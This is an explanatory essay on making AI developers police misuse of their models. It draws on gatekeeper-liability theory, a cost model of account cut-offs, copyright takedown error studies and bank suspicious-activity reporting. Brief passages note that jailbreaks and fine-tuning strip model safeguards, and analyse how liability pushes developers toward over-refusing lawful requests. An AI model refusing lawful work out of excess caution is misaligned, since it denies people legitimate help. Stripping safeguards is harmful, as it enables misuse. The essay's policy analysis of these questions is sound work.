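# Making AI developers police the misuse of their models, and what it costs

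## How enforcement through private companies works

Deputizing means using law, or the threat of liability, to make a private company prevent, detect or report other people's wrongdoing. Legal pressure leads banks to watch their customers for signs of money laundering and websites to take down pirated films, because the state struggles to catch the wrongdoers itself. Governments, courts and campaigners now put similar pressure on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People use these models to write software, draft letters and ask about medicines. Some people also use them to break into computers or defraud strangers, and a harmful request can look exactly like an innocent one.

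The economic argument for recruiting a private company starts from the cost of catching offenders. According to *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023), a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A government could therefore spend less on police and raise fines instead if offenders could pay them. Many cannot pay a large fine, and prison is expensive, so the government has to spend on detection. A company that already deals with the offender may notice the offense earlier and more cheaply.

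In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A gatekeeper controls something the wrongdoer needs but does not commit the wrong itself. A frontier developer controls access to its model.

### Four forms of deputizing

The most direct form is to make developers liable for harm that their users do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Under the strictest liability rule, the developer would owe the wallet's owner the money. American courts are already hearing a first set of suits over AI models, but many of them, such as Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, concern suicides, where the person harmed is the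 user rather than a third party.

Liability is attractive because it leaves the company free to choose its own precautions, but it can also penalize a company for looking for problems. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Zittrain (2006) describes two early cases about defamatory posts. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable because the court wrongly believed that CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a family-oriented service that did screen its message boards, to the stricter standard of a publisher, and acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the next year. Ramakrishnan sees a similar danger for AI, because a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate and disclose what its models can do.

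A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows stated steps, typically removing material after a complaint. American copyright law works this way for websites that host other people's uploads. The same rule would apply to an AI developer that ran a public gallery of pictures users had made with its model. If a film studio sent a notice and the developer took the picture down, the studio would have no claim against the developer. The company does not have to find the infringement itself, but it has little reason to dispute the notice.

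Under a duty to report, a company sends information to the authorities and leaves punishment to them. Banks have long had to report suspicious transactions. Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material that they come across, and that duty applies to a developer when a user uploads such an image to its chatbot. In a law enforcement referral, by contrast, the developer chooses to pass a user's details or conversations to the police.

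A duty to check identity requires the company to know who the customer is before it provides the service. OpenAI already verifies organizations that want certain capabilities, and since February 2026 it has let people verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. These checks are the company's own policy, but a statute could make them mandatory, as banking law did with know-your-customer checks.

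Some forms of private enforcement require more judgment from the company than others. Zittrain recounts that Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on some simple ground, and from chaperones, who know a client well enough to supervise what the client does. A reporting duty makes a company a whistleblower, and an identity check makes it a bouncer. Broad liability for harm caused by users pushes it toward being a chaperone. That role suits an accountant with forty clients much better than a company whose service is open to the public.

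### What a developer can see and stop

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so every request passes through them, whether it comes from a chat page or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. According to Ramakrishnan, this allows the developer to have software and staff look for suspicious queries, hold back some capabilities until users prove their age or profession, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also watch for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the model's refusals, and can suspend an account or correct the model when something goes wrong. All of these safeguards can be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body that Ramakrishnan cites, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the best-protected models required longer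 and more sophisticated attacks.

A developer sees less of how its model is used when the customer is a licensee, a business that builds on the model. The licensee usually works through the API. It may write its own standing instructions for the model and may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The developer still runs the fine-tuned copy and can revoke access to it, but the requests come from the licensee, and only the licensee knows who the users are. Fine-tuning through an API can also remove safeguards, and Ramakrishnan cautions that not every organization has the monitoring capacity to detect this.

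Some licensees hold a copy of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that takes a copy to build a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. After that, the developer relies on its contract and on what the university chooses to tell it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. A person with modest technical skill can then fine-tune away the refusals, and one research team showed how cheaply this works on Meta's Llama 2. The developer sees none of it and cannot take the release back. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, so far without success. Open release has real advantages, since outside scientists can study the weights directly and the most advanced capabilities do not stay with a few large companies. As a gatekeeper, though, the developer of an open-weight model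 has one moment to act, and it comes before release. (Developers can also stagger that moment. Anthropic gave one powerful model to custodians of critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely.)

Copyright owners ran into a similar problem twenty years ago. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of file-sharing software. The newest programs ran on users' own computers, often with no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to next press software developers to build in ways to recall or alter programs after users had them.

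### When gatekeeping is worth compelling

The power to stop a wrong does not by itself justify forcing a company to use it. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain reproduces:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- The gatekeeper's own incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
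- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, meaning the friction that policing brings into the gatekeeper's dealings with everybody else.

The case for making AI developers police misuse depends on the user and the model. A fraudster abroad using a false name is hard to punish directly, but ordinary prosecution may be enough for a local user with a job and a bank account. Developers also already have some incentive to prevent misuse. Several pledged publicly in 2023 to test their models for it, and none wants its product in the news after an attack. A legal duty adds only the policing that developers would not otherwise do, and the amount may vary widely between companies.

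The reliability condition looks the hardest to meet. A developer may block a user and still prevent no misuse if the user moves to a competitor or downloads an open-weight model. Huang shows that this displacement can lead companies to keep screening harder in response to each other. If two banks both screen customers at the sensible level, either one gains by screening a little harder, because money launderers then go to the other. The other bank catches up, and both end up spending more than the screening is worth to society.

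Deputized companies also respond to what the police do. Suppose the authorities raise penalties for offenders and cut back on detection, leaving overall deterrence unchanged. Huang finds that companies whose job is to block offenders will then do less, because fewer of their failures come to light. Companies whose job is to report offenders could do more or less, because they also face less risk of exposure, but each report now leads to a heavier penalty and so deters more. A government that hands over enforcement and cuts its own spending on detection therefore cannot expect the company's effort to stay the same.

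### The enforcer-firm

Kraakman was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a much larger kind of gatekeeper, the "enforcer-firm." This is a company at the center of the economy that polices the businesses it deals with because a public agency directs it to. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Google and Amazon to make them monitor third parties for privacy violations and for in-app purchases by children. Environmental regulators require BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms.

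An enforcer-firm usually has more power over the business it polices than an auditor has over a client. A company that dislikes its auditor can hire another one. The enforcer-firm, however, is usually the business's customer or controls its access to the market, and its main sanction is to end the relationship, which can be ruinous. A frontier developer fits this description only in part, because its users pay it, as audit clients do. A single subscriber still has no leverage and may lose a tool they use every day. A licensee that spends millions of dollars a year has more leverage, and a developer might well hesitate to cut it off.

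Van Loo sees solid reasons to use such firms, starting with their staff. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Such firms also often understand the technology better than officials do, and they learn much about their business partners through ordinary business. But Van Loo found that nobody had tested whether they make good regulators. There is some evidence on public inspectors. In one study, more frequent visits by the Environmental Protection Agency cut factory pollution by about three percent.

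Companies may also police only for show. One company sent written reprimands to a telemarketer that misled customers, and its representative then told the telemarketer that the emails were there "so nobody can say that I never told them lol."

Van Loo warns mainly of what he calls unaccountable authority. When a US agency makes rules, it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, and citizens can demand its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither law binds a company that writes the same rule into its contracts and enforces it by closing accounts. Judicial review offers little help, since courts have declined to treat even regulated electric utilities and nursing homes as part of the government. Customers can't easily punish a heavy-handed firm by leaving, because switching banks or social networks is hard and they rarely see enough of the enforcement to judge it. Regulators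 may also come to prefer industries with a few giant companies, because they are easier to deputize.

As a remedy, Van Loo proposes a public agency to oversee the company doing the enforcing. He cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an example of this working. The bureau found that credit reporting agencies were doing too little to check the businesses that supplied their data. Two years later, it found that monitoring had improved and that agencies had begun to refuse data from suppliers who broke the rules.

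### Why the company's threshold differs from society's

An agency that supervises a company's enforcement still has to know what good enforcement looks like. The company's own judgment is a poor guide because the company bears only some of the harm from being strict. Huang says it tends to ignore losses to lawful customers, other gatekeepers, and outsiders, such as a neighborhood that grows poorer when banks turn its residents away.

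Huang illustrates the first of these with an auditor who has two clients, one honest and one fraudulent. The fraud would cost society $800, and the auditor must pay for any fraud that gets through. A light check costs the auditor $50 per client and catches fraud half the time, while a thorough check costs $110 and catches it three-quarters of the time. The auditor prefers the thorough check because it cuts the combined cost of checks and expected liability from $500 to $420. But each client also pays $60 for a light check or $110 for a thorough one. With those costs included, the light check is better for society by $20.

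In Huang's example, bargaining between clients and the auditor makes the problem worse. The honest client pays for a light check, while the fraudulent client, who has more to gain, pays the auditor enough to skip the check altogether.

Similarly, Ramakrishnan argues that charging AI developers for every harm makes them too cautious, because general-purpose models produce large benefits that their developers never collect. If a developer had to pay for any self-harm that followed an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, its model would "clam up far more often than is desirable."

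Two inequalities capture the problem. Suppose a developer has some suspicion of a user and must decide whether to cut the user off. Let p be the chance that the user will do serious harm with the model over the next year, L the penalty the developer would then pay, and v the revenue it expects from the user. The developer does better by cutting the user off when

p × L > v

Now let H be the harm itself and b the full value of the user's lawful use, to the user and to everyone else who gains from it. For society, cutting the user off is worthwhile when

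p × H > b

In an invented example, the user pays $20 a month, so v is $240 a year. The harm would be $10 million and the developer would pay all of it, so L and H are both $10 million. The lawful use is worth $2,000 a year. The developer then acts once p passes 240 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0024% (about one in 42,000). Society's threshold is 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.02% (one in 5,000). That is more than eight times as high, so the developer acts at a lower probability than it should.

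Users whose risk falls between the two thresholds bear the damage. Suppose 10,000 users each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 million harm. The developer faces an expected penalty of $1,000 for each user, against $240 in revenue, so it closes all 10,000 accounts. On average, this prevents one $10 million harm and destroys lawful use worth about $20 million. This happens even though the penalty equals the harm, because the developer collects only 12 cents of each dollar of value that its service creates. In this example, the two thresholds would be equal at a penalty of $1.2 million.

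The developer makes the opposite error when L is far below H. L can be this low because nobody can trace the harm to the developer's model, because a statute caps the fine, or because the harm exceeds the company's assets. If the developer expects to pay only $100,000 for the same $10 million harm, it will keep a user until p reaches 0.24%, twelve times society's threshold. A user with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the harm has an expected cost to society of $10,000 and a lawful benefit of $2,000, but the developer keeps the account open because its own expected penalty is only $100.

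If half of the users who would do harm move to another model after being cut off, cutting them off prevents half as much harm, and society's threshold in the example doubles to 0.04%. The developer's threshold stays the same, because the developer avoids its own penalty even if the user moves to another model.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real, is not enough to judge a regime without estimates of how much harm the true positives would have done and how much the false positives lost. At society's threshold of 0.02%, a developer that acted exactly as it should would cut off 4,999 harmless people for every one who would have done damage. That is defensible if the damage would have been $10 million, but absurd if it would have been $500.

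The liability scholars Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil would hold companies liable for all the harm and subsidize them for the benefits they bring to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular user or request, because the developer would still avoid an expected penalty by refusing, however much public money it received. A subsidy would help only if it were tied to particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and such a scheme is hard to imagine for a technology with so many uses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability, under which a developer pays only when its decision was unjustified, but concedes that mistaken verdicts and the cost of lawsuits would still push it toward caution.

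The two inequalities can serve as a test for any regime that deputizes private companies, whether it relies on copyright notices, bank reports or closing chatbot accounts. The company knows v from its own books and can guess at L from the statute and past judgments. The other three quantities require evidence from outside the company: how often the people it flags would have done harm, how much of that harm the intervention prevented rather than moved elsewhere, and what lawful users lost.

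## Copyright takedown notices and the removal of lawful material

Since 1998, American copyright law has pressed online services to remove infringing material that their users post. The law penalizes services heavily for leaving infringing material up and hardly at all for removing lawful material, so they err toward removing material. Researchers know a lot about the resulting mistakes because Google sends copies of many of the complaints it receives to a public archive.

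### How section 512 works

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) created the copyright safe harbor for internet providers, websites that host users' uploads, and search engines. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) explains how the takedown process works and gives the most detailed account of its errors.

Suppose a user uploads a video that mocks a film and includes a few clips from it. The studio sends the hosting site a notice naming the film, giving the video's location and stating a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The sender swears under penalty of perjury to being authorized to act for the copyright owner, but not to the claim that the video infringes.

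The site must then remove the video "expeditiously," and some large services do so within minutes. It doesn't have to search for other copies, because the statute does not make the safe harbor conditional on monitoring. But it loses protection if it ignores infringement that it knows about or that is apparent from the facts in front of it. Courts have generally required knowledge of specific infringing items, not just a vague awareness that users infringe.

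The user can reply with a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake. The site forwards it to the studio and restores the video within fourteen business days unless the studio sues within ten. Even a user who is plainly in the right therefore loses the video for about two weeks. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this problem in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its commercials shortly before the election. A counter-notice also gives the sender of the complaint the user's name and address. One service told the researchers about allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed complaints about their former wives' pictures to get those details. Search engines do not have to notify the owner of a page that they have removed it from their results.

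Every service must also have a policy for closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances," but the statute defines neither phrase. Most services count each notice as a strike, so an unproven accusation can count toward the loss of an account. YouTube closed accounts after three strikes, although a user could clear one by completing an online "copyright school" and going six months without another strike. Another service suspended anyone who received a second notice.

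The penalty for false notices is weak. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes owes damages, but only for losses the victim can prove. In Lenz v. Universal, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. But the court required only that senders actually hold their belief, even if it is wrong.

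A service that loses the safe harbor, by contrast, can owe up to $150,000 for each infringed work. It earns close to nothing from any one video, so under the earlier two-threshold formula it has reason to remove material on slight suspicion.

### What the services do with notices

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices. Most of the services received dozens or hundreds of notices a year and had people read them. A smaller number received tens of thousands or millions, mostly generated by software, and had to use software to process them. Some services went beyond what the law requires by filtering uploads before anyone complained or by letting trusted copyright owners delete material directly.

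Nearly every service had stories of people using notices to silence critics or harass competitors, but most removed material when in doubt. Four reported removing everything senders asked them to remove. A service with an unusually careful review board described each refusal as "betting the company." At another, staff searched up to six times for the material named in a notice, for fear of missing something, and 7 to 8% of requests were for material that was not on its servers.

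Some services pushed back. One asked senders to withdraw notices against likely fair uses and sometimes succeeded, but it removed the material if the sender refused. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) reports that several low-volume services that read their notices closely rejected much larger shares than Google did, in some cases more than half. Google removed 97.5% of the material it was asked to remove, which was on the low side for companies that receive large numbers of automated notices. The gap suggests that a high compliance rate is a poor measure of the quality of the notices, though it does not prove that Google was careless, because the two groups hear from different kinds of senders.

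Only one interview participant reported seeing more than a handful of counter-notices a year. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the owner's own clerical errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators knew the owner would never sue them in those countries.

Users may rarely appeal because most notices are correct or because they are afraid to contest them. Services tended to blame fear, and one called counter-notices irrelevant in nearly all cases because the original notices sounded so threatening. However, the researchers did not interview any users, so their evidence on this point is secondhand.

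### How many notices are faulty

Urban and colleagues obtained 288,675 takedown notices from the public archive Lumen, covering May to October 2013. A single notice can list hundreds of links, and these contained about 108 million separate requests, 99.8% of them directed at Google's main web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, compared the work named in each request with the page it targeted, if the page still existed.

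All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, and more than two-thirds targeted sites for sharing or finding files, where piracy is common. Even so, 4.2% were plainly wrong because the page did not contain the work named. A notice on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a copy of the film "The House of Usher." Another, for HBO's series "Girls," targeted an episode of "New Girl." A third, for the talk show "Real Time with Bill Maher," targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent."

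A much larger share of the requests, 28.4%, raised questions about validity. Most of these did not clearly identify either the copyrighted work or the infringing copy, often because they pointed to a page listing many different files. Others targeted remixes, cover songs or other material that might qualify as fair use.

The researchers also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where most of the senders were individuals and small businesses. A larger share of these requests, 70.2%, was questionable. One woman in Sweden sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample, mostly to remove forum posts that she considered defamatory or harassing. None of her requests raised a real copyright claim, and the table excludes them.

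| | Web Search | Image Search, without the Swedish sender |
|---|---|---|
| Requests examined | 1,826 | about 816 |
| Questionable for any reason | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Work or copy not properly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Doubtful subject for a copyright notice | 2.3% | 15.1% |

Software seems to be bad at identifying the right material, while people often complain about things that copyright does not cover. Many of the Image Search senders wanted to remove photographs of themselves for privacy. A French theme park wanted a picture removed because it no longer matched the park's branding. The Image Search requests were also more likely to affect ordinary speech, since about 40% of them targeted social media, blogs or personal websites. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Joe Karaganis said that human senders were worse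 on average than automated ones. He saw automation as a problem because the volume of notices makes meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

### The critics' case

Advocates for copyright owners attacked the report within a month. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called it a policy piece "masquerading as an independent study." They pointed out that nearly all the data concerned a single search engine, Google's. Removing a search result does not delete the page, and Google has no uploader account to notify. The critics are right that the figures cannot describe notices in general, as the report concedes. YouTube did not contribute its notices to the archive, so the sample leaves out the best-known place where takedowns delete users' own work.

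Google also helped pay for the research. A Nova Southeastern University blog post, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright*, accepts that the company did not control the results but argues that the researchers' views align with its interests. That is a reason to examine their methods, but several of their choices favored the senders of the notices. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not inspect the targeted material, often because it was gone, and they assumed the request was valid unless other evidence suggested otherwise. They also accepted very vague descriptions of copyrighted works. Google had withheld duplicate requests and some of the notices it had rejected, which probably removed faulty ones from the archive. A peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), put the questionable share of web search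 notices slightly higher, at 31%.

The blog post also objects that an estimate scaled up from a sample of 1,826 requests to 108 million could be off by millions. The report gives a range of 2 to 7 million plainly wrong requests because it applies one margin of error, 2.29 percentage points, to every result. That margin suits a share near 50%. For a share of 4.2%, the usual formula gives about 0.9 points, or a range of roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million. This uncertainty does not change the conclusion. A random sample should include the Swedish sender in proportion to the thousands of requests she sent to Image Search, so her appearance was not the bad luck that the post suggests.

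The critics have a stronger case on the meaning of "questionable." The researchers did not do a full fair use analysis of any request. Madigan and Hartline object that remixes and covers are not inherently fair use, and the Nova post adds that a cover version requires a license. Some of the 7.3% would surely have turned out to be infringing. A request that pointed to a page of search results may have been sloppy but still concerned a pirated file.

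Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren examined requests that Google received about 9,890 web addresses in Israel's domain. About two-thirds did not involve copyright infringement, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clearly infringing uses and only 5% identified likely lawful ones. The 28.4% figure is best read as the share of requests that a person should have reviewed. The 4.2% figure is a firmer estimate of error, although Madigan and Hartline note that it represents about 77 requests and that some pages may have changed after the notice was sent.

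A company that faces ruinous damages for wrongly refusing a notice will comply with many bad ones, so Google's high compliance rate is weaker evidence that the notices were sound than the two critics suggest. If Google's average compliance rate of 97.5% held during those six months, it rejected about 2.5% of requests. Even if every rejected request was plainly wrong, another 1.7% of all requests, or about 1.8 million links, were plainly wrong and still succeeded.

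### From faulty notices to lost material

Not all of those 1.8 million links led to lawful material. The copy of "The House of Usher" did not infringe Usher's music, but it may well have been a pirated film. Other faulty notices removed nothing. For example, MarkMonitor, an enforcement company, sent some 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed the year before. Karaganis and Urban considered the risk to protected speech relatively low when senders targeted file-sharing sites, and higher when they used the same methods against ordinary websites.

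A valid notice can also remove lawful material. Services told Urban and colleagues that senders sometimes targeted an entire comment thread or page because of one link in it, and most services removed all of it. Counting faulty notices misses these losses. It also doesn't measure the value of the lost material, which could be anything from an unwatched clip to a political advertisement in the last weeks of a campaign.

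Erickson and Kretschmer tried to measure the losses more directly by studying 1,839 parodies of music videos that users uploaded in 2012. Their 2021 evidence review for CREATe, a copyright research center, reports that 40.8% had disappeared after four years and that copyright notices accounted for 32.9% of the removals. Many of the parodies should have qualified for an exception to copyright, but the researchers could not count the lawful videos lost without a legal judgment on each one.

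A French government survey in 2020 asked users what happened when they objected to a blocked upload. About a third of internet users had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13% of those had had at least one upload blocked. Of the people with a blocked upload, 58% challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. So about a third of the people with a blocked upload, some 700,000, got their material back. The survey relied on what people remembered, and a platform may restore an upload only because the copyright owner has lost interest. Still, a successful appeal is much stronger evidence that an upload was lawful than a researcher's guess about fair use.

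Daphne Keller, who used to work on removals at Google, collected these and other studies in a survey for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. One of them found that nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after receiving a takedown request. The researchers did not analyze what the missing tweets would have said, so some might have been infringing and others lawful.

### Test notices and paid appeals

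Researchers can avoid having to judge each notice by sending false ones about material they know is lawful. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright. She then complained to each provider under another identity, and seven removed the essay. A small study at Oxford used the same method with a passage on freedom of the press from John Stuart Mill's "On Liberty." A British provider removed it without question, while an American one asked the complainant for the formal statements the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

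These tests measure what happens to lawful material after a false complaint, which the archive studies cannot do. They involved very few companies and took place when a notice was still a letter or an email, so they cannot give a rate of over-removal for today's platforms. They are evidence, though, that services find it easier to comply than to check. Rishabh Dara later sent services in India increasingly unreasonable requests and also found considerable over-removal, including of material that the requests had not mentioned.

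Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy in a laboratory experiment. Participants played service providers, who decided whether to remove material after a complaint, and creators, who decided whether to object. Under rules resembling the present ones, providers removed too much and creators seldom disputed the decision. Fiala and Husovec then added an independent body that would review a removal if the creator put down a deposit. Creators who won got their deposit back, and the provider bore the cost.

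Providers made fewer mistakes under this arrangement, and creators disputed more of the decisions and earned more overall. The deposit discourages weak claims, while the charge penalizes providers for wrongful removals, which section 512 hardly does. However, the players had little at stake and did not face a media company's lawyers. In a survey of 1,296 people by Jon Penney, only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing than others to do so. The question was hypothetical, but the French figures suggest that many more people object when they have lost something of their own.

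### What takedown achieved

Copyright owners find the system useful because they can have material removed without paying for a lawsuit. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Karaganis and Urban. By June 2021 the total had passed 5 billion. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, argues that copyright owners would not pay for so many notices if they had no value.

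The growth in notices is weak evidence that piracy has fallen, though. Notices are easy to send, and a pirated film can reappear at a new address the next day, so copyright owners may need more notices because the old ones failed. Many of the worst sites are outside the United States and ignore American notices. Removing their links from Google makes the files harder to find but leaves them in place. Madigan and Hartline fault Urban and colleagues for not examining whether takedown reduces piracy, and the evidence does have that gap.

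Keller acknowledges a related gap in the studies surveyed. Many come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and they look for lawful material that services took down. Keller would like to see data from copyright owners, defamation victims and others on services' failures to remove unlawful material after a proper complaint. Without that data, nobody can say whether the services' caution reduced infringement a lot or a little.

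The safe harbor's benefit to online services is easier to see. Services told Urban and colleagues that they "live or die" by it, since damages for users' infringement could put a company out of business. Erickson and Kretschmer credit it with helping businesses built on users' uploads to grow. It may also have made more old music available. Erickson and Kretschmer cite a study by Paul Heald, which found that about three-quarters of a set of older songs were on YouTube, while only 27% of bestselling books from the same period were still available. Copyright owners apparently tolerated many of the uploads, which they could have had removed at any time.

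Compliance costs have been uneven across services. Large platforms could afford filters such as YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works, but small services feared that courts or copyright owners would come to expect the same from them. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet told the Senate that most services don't need such technology and can't get it, and that requiring it would destroy small and medium-sized competitors. Cooperation sometimes lowered the burden. After several large internet providers agreed with film and music companies on a system of warnings to subscribers, one provider's notices fell from about a million a year to around 100,000.

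### Cox v. Sony

The safe harbor is valuable only to a company that might otherwise be liable, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court greatly narrowed that liability in a case about Cox Communications, an internet provider. Internet providers only carry data, so they have nothing to take down, but they must still have a policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018, arguing that it had ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who downloaded songs illegally. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, Cox's piracy compliance manager had told his team to "F the DMCA." A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

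All nine justices sided with Cox. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the Court held a provider is not liable just because it knows about infringement and keeps serving the customer. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the outcome but argued for keeping broader grounds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The Court had taken a similarly narrow view of liability in 2023, when it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its platform.

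The ruling weakens the threat that made services cautious. A company with less to fear from refusing a notice can review it properly or simply ignore it. The evidence on over-removal comes from the years before Cox, when services believed that one mistake could bankrupt them, and their behavior may now change. Many will probably keep following section 512 anyway, because the systems are already in place and a company can still be liable in other ways, for instance if it profits directly from infringement that it has the power to control.

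In *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, the law firm Knobbe Martens suggests that the Cox decision may have implications for generative AI. A developer could reasonably argue that a general-purpose model is not tailored to infringement, even if some users infringe with it. But Cox only carried other people's files. When a model itself produces a close copy of a song, the copyright owner can accuse the developer of direct infringement, a claim the decision does not settle.

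### A 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Court reduced the pressure on services in copyright, but Congress had added a new removal duty for another kind of content. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also gave platforms that host users' content until May 19, 2026 to set up a complaints process. After a valid request from the person pictured, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

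The Act resembles section 512 but lacks most of its protections for the person who posted the material. It has no counter-notice, no procedure for restoring an image, and no special penalty for false requests. A platform is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but risks a federal penalty if it misses the 48-hour deadline. If services leaned toward removal under copyright notices, which set no fixed deadline, they are likely to remove images even more readily under the Act.

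That may be the right choice for this kind of material. An intimate image can do severe and lasting damage within hours, while a wrongly removed one often matters little to anyone except the person who posted it. This justifies acting on weaker evidence than for a disputed film clip. The justification is weaker when someone uses the process against a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. The Image Search sample included many people who used copyright notices to remove pictures of themselves or posts about themselves, so people want much more removed than any one statute covers. Some of them would now have a proper remedy, but others might use the new form for material the statute doesn't cover.

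The removal duty is little more than six months old, and outsiders will find it harder to check than copyright takedown. The Act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive, and nobody could put the images in a public archive for researchers to examine. Removal totals would not show how often the person pictured had been wronged.

### What carries over to AI models

A copyright notice comes from someone who claims to have been harmed, and it identifies the work and the location of the copy. An AI developer usually lacks this information. Congress gave copyright owners the job of finding infringement because they know what they own. A developer that has to prevent misuse of a hosted model must search its users' requests itself and guess the users' intent, often before any harm has occurred. The error rates for copyright notices therefore can't be applied directly to AI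 misuse. Even with the information in a notice, about one in 25 automated requests had the wrong target, and there is no obvious reason to expect a developer's classifier to do better on a harder question.

The incentives do carry over to AI developers where the penalties are structured the same way, since a developer is also seldom penalized for refusing a lawful request or closing a harmless account. The test notices are useful evidence because they isolate the company's decision from the quality of the complaint. AI researchers can run a comparable test by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses.

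The findings on appeals also apply fairly well to AI developers. A right to object does little for people who find the process frightening or slow, so a low number of appeals from banned users would be poor evidence that the bans were correct. The laboratory study suggests making the company pay when an independent reviewer finds it was wrong. That could work for a closed account, where the user has something definite to recover. It would not suit a single refused question, because most people would rather rephrase it or ask another model than put down a deposit and wait.

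Copyright researchers could also check Google's decisions by comparing the records of takedown notices with public web pages. A chatbot's refusal is recorded in a private conversation. The developer can count refusals, but outsiders cannot tell how many were mistaken unless users donate their conversations or the developer lets independent reviewers examine a sample.

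## What bank reporting of suspicious activity costs and yields

American banks must find suspicious conduct themselves, instead of relying on outside complaints as companies do in the copyright system, and report it to the government. The laws requiring this began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. An AI developer looking for misuse has a similar task, and some proposals would have developers file similar reports on chatbot users. Banks' reports are secret, so researchers can't sample them, and most of the evidence comes from the agencies that receive the reports and the auditors who check those agencies.

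### From a new account to a police search

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what a bank must do. Suppose the owner of a landscaping company opens a business account. The bank records and verifies the owner's name, address, date of birth and identification number, usually a Social Security number. It does the same for anyone else who owns at least 25% of the company and for one person who runs it. It also works out what the account is for, such as depositing clients' checks and paying monthly wages, and how risky the customer seems.

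After that, the bank monitors the account. For example, several cash deposits of $9,000 might arrive within two weeks, followed by a transfer of the whole sum abroad. Software or a teller flags the pattern, and an employee looks into it. If the employee finds a legitimate explanation, such as the company having sold equipment for cash, they close the alert. Otherwise, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

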